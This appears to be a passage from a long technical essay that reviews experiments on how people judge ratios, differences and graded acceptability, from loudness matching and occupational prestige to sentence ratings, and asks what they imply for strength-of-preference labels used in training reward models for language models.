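In *A common representation of perceived intensity and the near-miss to cross-modal commutativity*, Heller (2023) disputes the conclusion that commutativity holds across senses. To make a sound three times as loud as a light is bright, a person must measure the light from some reference brightness and the sound from some reference loudness. Heller argues that people supply these references themselves and that a reference can depend on whether the person is adjusting the stimulus or using it as the standard.

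Suppose a light seems 4 units brighter than a person's reference brightness. The person measures loudness from 2 units when adjusting a sound, but from 1 unit when using the sound as the standard. Doubling puts the sound 8 units above the 2-unit reference, at 10. As the standard, this sound is 9 units above the 1-unit reference, so tripling puts the light 27 units above the reference brightness. In the other order, tripling puts the sound at 14, which is 13 units above the reference when it becomes the standard, and doubling puts the light at 26. The person multiplies correctly at every step, but the order still changes the result slightly. Commutativity therefore fails by a small margin, which is why Heller calls the result a near miss.

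Heller's reanalysis of the 2021 data found that the reference depended on the stimulus's role for all but one participant. As in the example, the reference was consistently higher for the stimulus being adjusted, and when commutativity failed, doubling first usually gave the higher result. By the same arithmetic, a match followed by "six times" ends at 30, higher than both chains. Multiplicativity failed in that direction in the 2021 data, so a moving reference might explain some failures that look like a misuse of number words.

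Ellermeier and Kattner largely accept the idea and extend it to their own results. If people use one set of references within a sense and another across senses, the two routes will end at different levels even though each route is commutative. They maintain that this is compatible with a single inner ratio scale for sound and light. They answer the suggestion that they had too few observations by citing a close replication with more observations per person, in which 31% of tests failed, compared with 35% in their own study. They concede that the explanation is post hoc and that context effects could produce the same discrepancies. They suggest manipulating the references directly, for instance by changing the background light or noise.

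The replications haven't settled whether commutativity holds. In *About cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production*, Kohler and Heller repeated part of the 2021 experiment and found the evidence for commutativity inconclusive. *On cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production for loudness and brightness* describes a larger replication, which gave stronger evidence for commutativity in some people and against it in others. *Beyond the Regression Effect*, by Naumann and Oelert, reports an exploratory study that replaced the adjustments with choices between the two stimuli, so that neither had a special role.

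If commutativity holds, the inner ratio scale exists, but if it fails, the scale may still exist and the references may have moved. Without an independent way to measure the references, it is hard to say what result would count against the scale. Allowing for moving references is also little help to anyone who wants to use the stated numbers, because "three times" is informative only to someone who knows the reference.

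### Numbers that require mental arithmetic

Magnitude estimation has another problem that production tasks avoid. In *Further evidence of the invalidity of the magnitude estimation method*, Masin, Weiss and Brancaccio (2021) had people judge the brightness of a gray disk inside a larger square. The disk looks brighter when it gives off more light and darker when the square gives off more light. If these two effects add, a given change to the square should shift every judgment by the same amount, so plotting judged brightness against the disk's luminance should give parallel curves, one for each square.

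Three groups judged the same displays, each by a different method. The curves were roughly parallel for the groups that used a graphic rating scale or estimated ratios, but spread apart for the group that used magnitude estimation. Masin and colleagues attribute the spread to mental arithmetic, since only magnitude estimation required people to multiply and divide in their heads. For example, someone who has called one disk 40 and thinks the next is one and a half times as bright has to work out 60.

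The experiment can't show which curves are right, because nobody knows independently that the two influences add. But the second and third groups both judged ratios, and only one group's curves diverged, so arithmetic is a plausible cause of the divergence. A developer who insists on ratios would do better to ask annotators how many times better A is than B, instead of calling one response 10 and asking them to score the others in proportion.

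### A stated ratio between two responses

Participants in these experiments generally kept the number words in order. In the 2021 study, every participant's average setting rose from "equally" to "twice" to "three times". If annotators use the words as consistently for text, a response that an annotator calls three times as good is probably a larger improvement than one the same annotator calls twice as good, at least when the comparisons are of the same kind.

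Doing arithmetic with the words is much riskier. If an annotator says that A is twice as good as B and that B is three times as good as C, the developer cannot safely record A as six times as good as C. When people doubled and tripled the loudness of a tone in succession, the result was louder than "seven times as loud". Taking logarithms to get reward gaps doesn't help. "Twice" would become a gap of 0.69 and "six times" a gap of 1.79, but the second gap is 2.6 times the first only if the words stand for 2 and 6. Pooling annotators is also a problem because some people in the 2021 study satisfied multiplicativity and others didn't.

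With tones, an experimenter could in principle estimate what each number word means to each person and correct for it, because sound has a physical scale. Participants could turn the intensity up in small steps, starting each step from the previous result, and the experimenter could check in decibels whether two series of adjustments had ended at the same intensity. Annotators can't turn up the quality of a response this way, and developers can check whether two responses are equally good only by getting another judgment. Linguists have still used magnitude estimation to grade sentences, but they can't run these tests on the grades in the same form.

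The participants also had an easier task than annotators. They judged half-second stimuli on one quality at a time, could repeat the stimuli as often as they liked, and made every adjustment many times. An annotator compares two responses that may differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, and usually states the ratio only once. Even with the easier task, the final sound levels that one person set under the same instructions in the 2026 experiment typically had a standard deviation of about 6 dB. If loudness doubles every 10 dB, that is a factor of about 1.5, so a single judgment of "twice" could easily have come out as "three times".

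## Whether an interval scale lies beneath difference judgments

People who don't use "twice" literally may still have a sound sense of how far apart two things are. In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested that a person comparing two things perceives only one relation between them, and reports it as a ratio or a difference depending on which the experimenter asks for. If he was right, an annotator who calls one response "three times as good" as another and an annotator who calls it "6 points better" may have had the same impression.

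*Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* (Narens, 2006) describes an earlier loudness experiment that Torgerson partly relied on. Participants set a tone between two others, once to make the differences in loudness equal and once to make the ratios equal. If the outer tones had loudness 1 and 9, a middle tone of 5 would make the differences equal and a tone of 3 would make the ratios equal. But 13 of the 18 participants chose the same setting for both tasks.

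The conjecture is testable even though nobody knows how people choose their numbers, because true ratios and true differences put pairs in different orders.

| Pair | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 1.67 |

The step from 3 to 5 is a larger difference than the step from 1 to 2, but a smaller ratio. Someone who computed both differences and ratios would therefore order these two pairs one way when asked about differences and the other way when asked about ratios, while someone who perceived a single relation would give the same order both times. The test assumes only that people give larger numbers to larger impressions, but the experimenter must vary both members of the pair. Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, points out that when participants compare everything with one fixed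 standard, differences and ratios rise together, so such experiments could not test the conjecture that people perceive a single relation.

### The 4-versus-64 experiment

Hardin and Birnbaum (1990), in *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, ran the test on prestige, which, like the quality of text, has no physical unit. They paired each occupation in one list of seven with each in another, making 49 pairs. Trash collector and physician appeared in both lists. Fifty undergraduates judged every pair twice. In the difference task, they rated how much more prestigious one occupation was than the other on a scale from −6 to 6. In the ratio task, they wrote 100 if the two were equal, 200 if the first was twice as prestigious, and so on.

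The instructions for the ratio task included examples, which ran from one-fourth to four times for 26 of the students and from one sixty-fourth to 64 times for the other 24. Hardin and Birnbaum encouraged both groups to use any numbers they thought appropriate, including ones not among the examples. If people mean their ratios literally, the examples should make no difference.

In the group with examples up to 4, the median student judged a physician to be 4 times as prestigious as a trash collector, and 4 was also the most common answer. Only three students gave a higher number, and none went above 8. In the group with examples up to 64, the median answer was 64, which 13 of the 24 students gave. One gave 65, and only two gave less than 16.

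Within each group, the ratio answers and the difference answers put the pairs in nearly the same order, as Torgerson's conjecture predicts. The curve connecting them was nearly exponential, meaning that each additional step on the difference scale multiplied the ratio answer by about the same factor. The pattern is easier to see in idealized form, with the trash collector at 0 and the physician at 10 on a scale of prestige:

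| Gap in prestige | Ratio answer, examples up to 4 | Ratio answer, examples up to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 22.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 64 |

Each number in the last column is the cube of the number to its left. The two groups' actual median answers followed roughly this relation across all the pairs, so the examples affected many answers besides the one for the most extreme pair.

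Birnbaum's subtractive theory explains both curves. Write s(A) and s(B) for the prestige of two occupations in a person's mind. In both tasks the person subtracts one from the other, and then converts the result into an answer:

difference answer = J₁(s(A) − s(B))

ratio answer = J₂(s(A) − s(B))

The theory allows the judgment functions J₁ and J₂ to depend on the examples, the range of items and other details of the procedure. Birnbaum explains that J₂ is exponential because people treat the examples 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4, each double the last, as equally spaced categories, like "worse", "slightly worse", "equal", "slightly better" and "better". Someone who wants the top category writes whatever number the experimenter has assigned to it. Annotation guidelines that give "four times as good" as an example could therefore determine the size of the largest answers.

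Hardin and Birnbaum say that leaving out the examples would not solve the problem. They cite an experiment in which people could use any numbers they liked. The answers varied enormously and still depended on how the experimenter had spaced the items. Participants who settled on a certain range of numbers themselves behaved like participants who had been led to that range by examples.

An earlier experiment on heaviness found a similar but less consistent effect. Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984), in *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, had 24 people lift pairs of hidden weights between 20 and 290 grams. The average ratio for the heaviest and lightest weights was 25 with examples up to 32, and 8.3 with examples up to 8. With examples up to 4 it was 11, so people did not just stop at the top example. Only one of the eight people in that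 group never went above 4, and three gave an answer of 60 or more at least once. Hardin and Birnbaum later wrote that people called the same ratio 4, 8 or 32 depending on the examples, which overstates how closely the answers matched the examples. Examples can change ratio answers a great deal, but they don't always determine them.

### The scale behind the numbers

If the students all subtracted, it should be possible to recover one scale of prestige from all three sets of answers. Hardin and Birnbaum used the difference ratings as they stood and took logarithms of the ratio answers, which turns equal multiplications into equal steps. They then set the trash collector at 0 and the physician at 10 and estimated the rest. Here are six of the other ten occupations:

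| Occupation | From differences | From ratios, examples up to 64 | From ratios, examples up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Nurse | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Police officer | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Carpenter | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Car mechanic | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Factory worker | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The carpenter's position varies the most, by 1.1 points. Numbers that differed by a factor of 16 for the same pair therefore contain nearly the same information about the gaps. An analyst can recover that information only by knowing that the examples were geometric. A developer who received only the stated ratios, from several vendors with different guidelines, would not know how to convert them. The table also shows group averages, and a group can have a stable scale when many of its members don't.

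The difference ratings nearly formed an interval scale. The students slightly exaggerated small differences, and the ratio answers showed the same tendency. This effect accounted for only about 2% of the systematic variation in each set of answers. It could matter more for language models, because developers often compare two responses of similar quality, and a rating of "slightly better" may overstate the difference between them.

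### The rival theory of two operations

The psychologists Stanley Rule and D. W. Curtis argued that people can use both subtraction and division. In their theory, people divide when asked for ratios, but the numbers they state exaggerate the result because large numbers feel smaller than they are. A stated ratio is the inner ratio raised to a power, which averaged 1.47 in ten of their experiments. At that average, "seven times" would stand for an inner ratio of 3.76. Number words can't be taken literally under this theory either, but it still predicts that difference and ratio judgments will put pairs in different orders.

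Birnbaum compared the theories on nine experiments covering heaviness, loudness, pitch, darkness, the likeableness of adjectives, and the positions of cities. Subtraction alone fit better than the theory of two operations in all nine when the power in that theory was fixed at 1.47, and in eight when it was fixed at 3. When the power was fitted to the data, the two theories did about equally well, but the theory of two operations needed a power above 3 in all but one experiment, far outside the range Rule and Curtis had found.

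A very high power helps the theory of two operations fit the data because it allows the inner values to be close together, and pairs of numbers in a narrow range, such as 1 to 1.3, have nearly the same order by ratio as by difference. *Psychological Scaling with "Ratios" and "Differences" (2016)* illustrates this with a partial replication of the prestige experiment on the web. The subtraction model had a squared error of 1.74, and the literal ratio model had 4.83. The theory of two operations reached 1.75 only with a power of 9.73. If that theory is right, people think a physician is 18% more prestigious than a factory worker but report the ratio as about five.

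In 1981, Rule, Curtis and a colleague found that ratio and difference judgments of heaviness put pairs of weights in different orders. For the ratio task, they gave each group of people a different standard weight and compared answers across groups. Mellers and colleagues used the same weights and lifting procedure but had every participant judge all the combinations, and the two tasks produced a single order for 21 of the 24 participants. In a second experiment, they varied the standards and examples between groups, and could make the answers look consistent or inconsistent with division by changing which group saw which examples. They conclude that different groups convert impressions into numbers differently, so an order that combines answers from different groups has no clear meaning.

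One of the three exceptions volunteered that he had decided there were exactly eight weights, numbered them 1 to 8, and calculated a difference or a ratio from the numbers. An annotator who privately scores each response out of 10 and divides one score by the other could produce equally convincing ratios, but they would depend on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

Most of the evidence for subtraction comes from Birnbaum and his collaborators. *Non-symbolic estimation of big and small ratios with accurate and noisy feedback* (Morton, Grice and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider literature and finds no clear consensus, although most of the studies it cites favor a single operation, usually subtraction.

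### Subtraction or division

If people perceive only one relation between two items, that relation might be a ratio, which they report even when asked for a difference. Torgerson thought that no experiment could settle whether the relation is a ratio or a difference, and that choosing between them would be "a decision, not a discovery". Replacing each scale value s with e^s turns the differences into ratios without changing the order of the pairs.

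For the same reason, a good fit to a ratio formula proves little. *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison* (Hagerty and Birnbaum, 1978) recounts an experiment in which people judged the ratio of one American city's "easterliness" to another's. Such a ratio has no meaning without a chosen zero point on the map, but people answered anyway, and their answers fit the ratio formula well. When the experimenters treated the answers as real ratios, the judgments of easterliness and westerliness produced two maps with different distortions. When they treated the answers as differences, they got a single map that resembled the real one.

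Hagerty and Birnbaum tried to get around Torgerson's problem by asking 23 students to compare differences in how likeable a person would be if described by various adjectives. The students judged simple ratios and differences in likeableness. They also judged how many times larger one difference was than another, and did three similar tasks with two pairs of adjectives.

Taken literally, the ratio judgments implied values of 2.67 for "sincere", 1.45 for "excited", 1.40 for "thrifty" and 0.36 for "mean". The gap between "sincere" and "excited" (1.22) should therefore be larger than the gap between "thrifty" and "mean" (1.04), but most students rated it smaller.

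When the students compared two gaps, however, they seemed to divide. Suppose the first gap is 4 or −4, depending on which adjective it favors. If the second gap shrinks from 2 to 1, division changes the answers from 2 and −2 to 4 and −4, so they move apart. Subtraction changes them from 2 and −6 to 3 and −5, so both go up. The students' answers moved apart, and no judgment function that preserves order could create this pattern from subtraction. When asked for a ratio of two ratios instead, the students gave answers that fit a difference between two differences.

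Hagerty and Birnbaum's explanation is that likeableness has no natural zero, but a difference in likeableness does, which is no difference. People may be able to divide when a zero exists and fall back on subtraction when it doesn't. Line length also has a natural zero, and Birnbaum notes that an experiment on it found evidence of both division and subtraction.

Preference strength is also a difference, so people may be able to judge ratios between preferences even if they can't judge ratios between responses. The numbers they state could still be unreliable, because Hagerty and Birnbaum tested the pattern of answers but did not vary the examples, which went up to 8 times. The task was also hard. Some participants in a pilot experiment failed to follow the instructions despite training, and the students in the main experiment spent up to five hours on it.

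A supporter of division could still replace every s with e^s throughout the theory and reproduce all six orders equally well. But a single judgment about two gaps would then involve two different scales of likeableness, and people would have to perform an odd operation that nobody had asked for. The argument for subtraction relies on two reasonable assumptions, neither of which has been observed: that a theory without such complications is better, and that an adjective's likeableness stays the same when the question changes.

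### The inner ratio scale found in loudness experiments

The commutativity tests described earlier are compatible with all this, although psychologists took them as evidence that loudness has an inner ratio scale. A listener who adds a constant step for each number word also passes them. For example, Ben, the invented listener whose "twice" and "three times" meant factors of 2.5 and 4, could equally be adding 0.92 and 1.39 (ln 2.5 and ln 4) on a logarithmic scale.

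The settings don't fix the factors either. Squaring both of Ben's factors and every loudness value would describe the same settings. On the logarithmic scale, squaring doubles every value, which only changes the unit. Because the unit and the zero are both arbitrary, the settings determine an interval scale.

Narens proves that Torgerson's conjecture follows if a single ratio scale describes how listeners adjust tones both by ratios ("make it three times as loud") and by differences ("add the difference in loudness between these two tones"). The difference adjustments must then also be multiplications on that scale. The single-scale assumption can be tested, because it implies that a ratio adjustment and a difference adjustment should give the same result in either order.

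If listeners were judging true ratios and differences, the order of the adjustments would matter. Starting from a loudness of 10, adding 4 and then tripling gives 42, but tripling and then adding 4 gives 34. In a 2003 experiment that Narens describes, six listeners started from a 65-decibel tone and made both kinds of adjustment in both orders. Four ended at about the same level either way. Those four seem to have treated "three times" and "add this difference" as the same kind of instruction. Six people are too few to show how common this is, and failing to find a reliable difference is weaker evidence than showing that two levels are equal.

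Narens also warns against reading the mathematics as a description of experience. He regards commutativity as a regularity in people's behavior and doesn't think it shows that they judge ratios. So the results of the commutativity tests and of Birnbaum's experiments can both hold. The evidence for an inner ratio scale is evidence for steps of constant size, which the subtractive theory also predicts.

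### Teaching people to judge ratios

Teaching people how a ratio differs from a difference doesn't appear to make them judge the two differently. Rose and Birnbaum (1975), in *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, showed people pairs of three-digit numbers and asked them to divide a line in proportion to either the ratio or the difference, without calculating. In a second experiment, they first taught 18 people the arithmetic, including why 2 and 3 are as far apart as 3 and 4 but have a different ratio. The participants' answers to the two tasks were still almost identical.

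Feedback works better. Morton and colleagues never mentioned ratios or differences to their participants, who saw two circles of different brightness or two lines of different length and clicked somewhere along an unmarked bar. A colored oval then showed where they should have clicked. The correct position depended on the difference between the two items for one group, the ratio of the larger to the smaller for another, and the ratio of the smaller to the larger for the third. After 336 trials, all the groups had learned their rule about equally well. The correlation between a person's clicks and the correct positions averaged 0.92, excluding ten of the 40 people in the line experiment, who had not learned the task well enough.

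To test whether people had memorized the position for each of the 28 pairs, Morton and colleagues repeated the experiments with a fixed random error added to each pair's correct position. Participants mostly ignored the errors and followed the underlying rule, which they could not have done by memorizing positions.

Training can bring people close to judging by ratios, but differences still influence most of them. In the experiments with accurate feedback, 28 of the 38 people trained on ratios gave answers that depended on both ratios and differences. Of the 20 trained on differences, 13 relied on differences alone.

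It would be hard to train annotators this way. The correct positions came from the screen's brightness settings and the lines' lengths in pixels, so participants could learn a physical formula whether or not it matched what they perceived. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a response. A company could use its own experts' ratings as feedback, which might well make annotators more consistent, but the annotators would then be learning how the experts use numbers.

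### Asking which gap is larger

A developer could also ask which of two gaps is larger, a question judges can answer without numbers. Economists had long discussed differences in utility (how much a person values something) without a precise theory of how to measure them. Suppes and Winet (1955) supplied one in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proving that comparisons of two gaps measure utility on an interval scale if they satisfy certain conditions.

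With only a few items, the order of the differences isn't enough to determine an interval scale. Suppose a person ranks three responses A, B and C from best to worst. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so we can set C at 0 and A at 1, which leaves only B unknown. If the person says that A beats B by more than B beats C, then B lies below 0.5. It could be 0.49, which makes the gaps almost equal, or 0.1, which makes the first gap nine times the second.

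More responses narrow the range. Suppose the person judges D to be exactly halfway between A and C, and E exactly halfway between D and C. That puts D at 0.5 and E at 0.25. If B is better than E, it must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and a response halfway between D and E would cut that range in half again. With an unlimited supply of such responses, B's position can be found to any precision. Suppes (1969), a reprint of the paper, includes a note that six items cannot satisfy the axioms, but that adding more would presumably bring the measurement closer to satisfying them.

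An interval scale also requires the answers to be consistent with each other. If A beats B by more than D beats E, and B beats C by more than E beats F, then A must beat C by more than D beats F. If someone's answers often break this rule, no interval scale fits them.

Real answers contain mistakes, and nobody can write a response that is exactly halfway between two others. Ten responses also form 45 pairs, which would mean 990 questions about which of two gaps is larger. A statistical method called maximum likelihood difference scaling deals with these problems by asking only some of the questions and assuming that people sometimes err, mostly when the gaps are close in size. In its usual form, the probability of calling the first gap larger is

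P = Φ( (first gap − second gap) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise. The analyst then finds the values of the items that make the recorded answers most probable. If σ is the same for every comparison, the method can recover the gaps well from a moderate number of answers. If factual errors are harder to compare than matters of style, it can distort the gaps, much as uneven noise distorts rewards under the Bradley-Terry model.

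The wording of the question also matters. If a person's sense of time saved is roughly logarithmic, an improvement from 1 minute saved to 3 may seem larger than an improvement from 30 to 40, although the second saves five times as many additional minutes. The answers would form an interval scale of how different the responses seem, but a developer who added up the gaps on that scale would choose the model that saves less time.

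One remedy is to ask for a choice. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe Suppes's approach to utility as representing differences in preference while keeping a connection to choices. For example, someone due to receive B and D could be allowed to exchange either B for A or D for C, but not both. If the two exchanges don't affect each other's value, the person's choice shows which improvement is worth more to them.

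For a reward model, the useful comparisons are between pairs from different prompts, as in the question Chittepu and colleagues proposed. Comparing gaps this way gives all the prompts a common unit but leaves each prompt with its own zero. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem allows exactly that freedom, so in principle enough consistent answers would give a developer everything needed to make trade-offs between prompts. The experiments on prestige, likeableness and heaviness make it plausible that people have such a scale for a single quality. None of them tested whether people can put very different qualities on the same scale, as an annotator must when comparing a better joke on one prompt with a corrected drug dose on another.

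## How consistently people grade text and model responses

Linguists have been asking people to grade text for much longer than language model developers have. They usually ask about acceptability, which is how good or bad a sentence sounds to a native speaker. Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, compare acceptability to loudness or pain, because only the speaker perceives it and researchers have to rely on the speaker's report.

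Sentences can be more or less acceptable to native speakers. *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)* (2025) contains crowdsourced judgments from native speakers on 1,000 English examples from textbooks and a linguistics journal. The judgments matched the linguists' classification of the examples as well-formed or not in about 83% of cases, and judgments between acceptable and unacceptable were common.

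Acceptability, or how right a sentence sounds, is simpler to judge than the quality of a model response, which can also be wrong, unsafe or too long. If people can't report degrees of acceptability well, they are unlikely to do better with response quality.

### Magnitude estimation of sentences

In 1996 the linguists Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace proposed grading sentences by magnitude estimation, the method Stevens had used for loudness and brightness. Participants usually practice by judging the lengths of lines, then grade each sentence relative to a moderately acceptable reference sentence with a fixed grade, such as 100. The method was meant to improve on rating scales in two ways. People could use as many grades as they could tell apart, and the reference sentence would serve as a unit, so equal differences in the numbers would mean equal differences in acceptability.

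*Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory* (Dillon and Wagers, 2019) describes how Bard and colleagues checked the method without a physical scale. People expressed acceptability with line lengths as well as numbers, and the results were very similar. This is good evidence that a stable impression lies behind both kinds of answer, but like Stevens's matches between senses, it can't show that "twice" means double.

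Acceptability also has no zero point, which ratios require. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments* draws on about 20 experiments to argue that participants have to invent one, so their ratings can be compared at most within one person and against one reference sentence. When two experiments used different reference sentences, ratings from one did not predict ratings from the other. Participants also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable. They may have been using the reference number as a cutoff between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences instead of as a unit of measurement.

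In 2011 Jon Sprouse adapted Narens's tests to sentences. According to Dillon and Wagers, he found that commutativity (the same result in either order) does not hold for acceptability, a worse result than for loudness. Schütze and Sprouse suggest that the lack of a zero point may explain this. But if people added a constant step for each number word, commutativity would hold even without a zero, so the failure suggests that the step for a given word was not even constant.

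Schütze and Sprouse report that participants given the open scale use a small set of numbers repeatedly, often multiples of five or ten, and may be treating the task as a rating scale with no upper limit. Birnbaum explained ratio judgments of prestige in much the same way.

### Comparing magnitude estimation with simpler scales

Magnitude estimation could still be useful if its numbers distinguished sentences better than ratings do. Weskott and Fanselow tested this with German word order in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*. German speakers can put the object before the subject in a clause like "that the president has received the sheik", but the result sounds odd out of context. Weskott and Fanselow measured the share of the variation in people's answers that word order explained. This share is lower for a method that picks up more random variation.

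In the first two experiments, one group of 48 students gave yes-or-no judgments of whether sentences were acceptable in one session and rated them on a seven-point scale in another, two weeks apart. A second group of 48 did the same with yes-or-no judgments and magnitude estimation. When the object was a direct object, word order accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation under every method. When it was an indirect object, which sounds less odd in front, word order accounted for 83% of the variation in one of the two sets of yes-or-no judgments and 91% to 96% in the other sets of judgments.

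These shares are so high because Weskott and Fanselow first averaged the answers to each sentence over many people. In the third experiment, 24 students judged three word orders with both the seven-point scale and magnitude estimation, so the answers could also be averaged over sentences, separately for each student. Averaging over students again gave almost the same result for the two methods. But when the answers were averaged over sentences, word order accounted for 79.3% of the variation in the seven-point ratings and only 54.4% in the magnitude estimates. Most of the drop came from the sentences with the direct object in front.

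Letting people choose any number added variation between them that was unrelated to the sentences. A linguist who averages over a group may never notice this variation, but a developer who has only one annotator's number for each pair of responses can't average it out.

The yes-or-no judgments also did strikingly well. Each person answers only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", but the share of people who answer "acceptable" can take many values. With four people, it can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A Bradley-Terry reward model also gets its degrees by combining many binary choices.

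### Repeating the judgments

*Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) compared the reliability of several methods on the same 300 English sentences from linguistics articles. The sentences formed 150 pairs, each with one sentence that the linguists had called acceptable and one that they had not. Online participants rated single sentences on a five-point scale, gave magnitude estimates, chose between the two sentences of a pair, or chose between two sentences drawn at random. After a few minutes of spotting differences between pictures, they judged the same items again in a new order. Separate groups of participants gave a third set of judgments.

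For each pair, Langsford and colleagues tested whether the judgments of the two sentences differed by a statistically significant amount. They then counted how many of the 150 conclusions changed when they used the repeated judgments or the new people's judgments instead.

| Method | Changed, same people | Changed, new people | No clear difference at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 11 | 17 | 24 |
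| Magnitude estimates, logarithms | 18 | 28 | 44 |
| Magnitude estimates, standardized logarithms | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Choices within the pair | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Choices between random sentences | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| Scale inferred from the random choices | 12 | 18 | 31 |

With the full sample, conclusions changed only between a clear difference and no clear difference, never from clearly favoring one sentence to clearly favoring the other. The differences between methods in the number of changed conclusions were small enough to be due to chance. The differences in the last column are larger than chance would explain, and magnitude estimates did worse there than five-point ratings.

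Standardizing the magnitude estimates means subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of that person's answers. This helped more when the comparison was with new people (changes fell from 28 to 21) than with the same people (from 18 to 15). Much of the noise in magnitude estimates therefore seems to come from differences in how people use numbers. A developer can correct for these differences if each annotator grades enough pairs to reveal them.

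The experiment can't show that individuals were as consistent as the "same people" column suggests. Each participant rated only 40 of the 300 sentences, so about 18 people rated each sentence, and the conclusions are based on their average ratings. Some of those 18 could have changed their ratings in opposite directions without changing the average. Langsford and colleagues found that reliability improved little beyond about 13 judgments per sentence, but preference datasets seldom have more than a handful per comparison.

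Asking people to compare two sentences directly was the most sensitive method, but it also produced some odd answers. In 14 of the 150 pairs, participants clearly preferred the sentence that linguists had marked as worse. With each of the other methods, participants disagreed with the linguists on at most two pairs. For example, people preferred "There are leaves green" to "There are leaves burnt" when they saw the two together, but favored "There are leaves burnt" when the sentences were not presented as a pair. Langsford and colleagues suspect that because the sentences were otherwise identical, people noticed the familiar association between "green" and "leaves" and responded to that. Annotators also see two responses side by side, and a difference that stands out in the comparison may have little effect on a user who sees only one of them.

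### Whether the steps of a rating scale are equal

The scale in the last row of the table comes from a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927 and that is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. It places two sentences further apart the more consistently people choose one over the other, without anyone having to report how large the difference is. Across the 300 sentences, the correlation between this scale and the average five-point ratings was about 0.95. Langsford and colleagues conclude that linguists need not worry much that the distances between rating options are unknown or vary from person to person.

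If that holds for model responses, developers could more confidently treat strength labels as an interval scale. But a correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence of equal steps than it sounds. If you square numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squares correlate with the originals at 0.97, yet the step from 0.8 to 1 becomes nine times as large as the step from 0 to 0.2 (0.36 versus 0.04). The Thurstone scale also derives its distances from how consistently people choose, so close agreement with it would show that ratings track how easily people can tell two sentences apart. That may be enough for acceptability, but when people compare responses, an obvious spelling mistake can be easier to notice than a hidden dosing error that matters much more.

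Dillon and Wagers are more worried about unequal steps, which can make a nonexistent effect appear. Suppose the lower grades on a scale are half as wide as the upper ones. An error that reduces every sentence's acceptability by the same amount might then lower a good sentence by one grade and a poor one by two, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the error does more harm to poor sentences. Standardizing doesn't help if everyone's lower grades are narrow, because it only shifts and stretches the whole scale.

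They don't claim that this has happened often in linguistics. When they reanalyzed one well-known result, they found that unequal steps did not explain it. But they cite a case from the psychology of reasoning in which this kind of artifact misled researchers for decades. They propose estimating where people place the boundaries between grades, much as *Beyond Binary Preferences* does for strength labels.

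The same error could easily occur with model responses. A developer might find that annotators call a correction "much better" when the original response was poor and "slightly better" when it was good. The developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the correction matters more in a poor response or whether a smaller improvement is enough for annotators to say "much better" there.

### Scales for model responses

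Developers use short scales to compare responses, but the scales differ. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 and Llama 3 chose among four levels of strength, and those for the MultiPref dataset marked a preference as clear or slight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered seven options. Six were the grades from −3 to 3 that some of the same researchers later used in HelpSteer3-Preference, and the seventh was for pairs in which neither response was valid. They deliberately left out a tie so that annotators would have to look for small differences and choose a side. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like responses that draw on their personal information, used five options with "about the same" in the middle.

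How often annotators use each grade depends on which options they are given. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the overall label was "slightly better" for 33% of comparisons and "better" or "much better" for 45%. The other 22% averaged out to no preference, although annotators could not choose that option. In the memory study, 18% of the judgments that passed quality checks were ties, about 47% were slight preferences, and 35% were strong ones.

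The frequencies also depend on which pairs the annotators see. For each participant in the memory study, the researchers prepared 100 pairs of responses and kept the 15 in which the use of personal information made the responses differ most. Random pairs would probably have produced more ties. A developer can't compare two datasets by their share of "much better" labels without knowing how each was assembled.

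### Agreement on direction and agreement on strength

Three to five annotators labeled most comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference. Before filtering, their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.489. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to get people to agree on both the direction and the strength of a preference. Agreement rose to 0.843 with the same filters as in HelpSteer3-Preference, which keep the three most similar annotations for each comparison and then drop the 10% of comparisons in which even those were more than two points apart. Dropping the comparisons that averaged 0 raised it to 0.878.

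The filters would raise the figure for any group of annotators. If five people answer −2, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the three most similar answers are 1, 1 and 2, so the calculation leaves out the person who preferred the other response.

The filters also guarantee that the remaining annotators agree on which response is better. Because there is no grade of 0, two annotators who prefer different responses can be within two points of each other only if one answered −1 and the other 1. Any three answers that mix −1 and 1 have an average that rounds to 0, and the researchers excluded those comparisons. So the 22% that averaged 0 are the comparisons in which the remaining annotators disagreed about which response was better. In the final dataset, they disagree only about how much better it is.

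A figure of 0.878 might suggest that those disagreements are small, but direction alone could account for most of it. Suppose annotators always agreed on direction and then picked "slightly better", "better" or "much better" at random. Two annotators' codes would differ by an average squared distance of 4/3. Codes drawn at random from all six grades would differ by 28/3. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of these numbers:

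1 − (4/3) / (28/3) = 0.86

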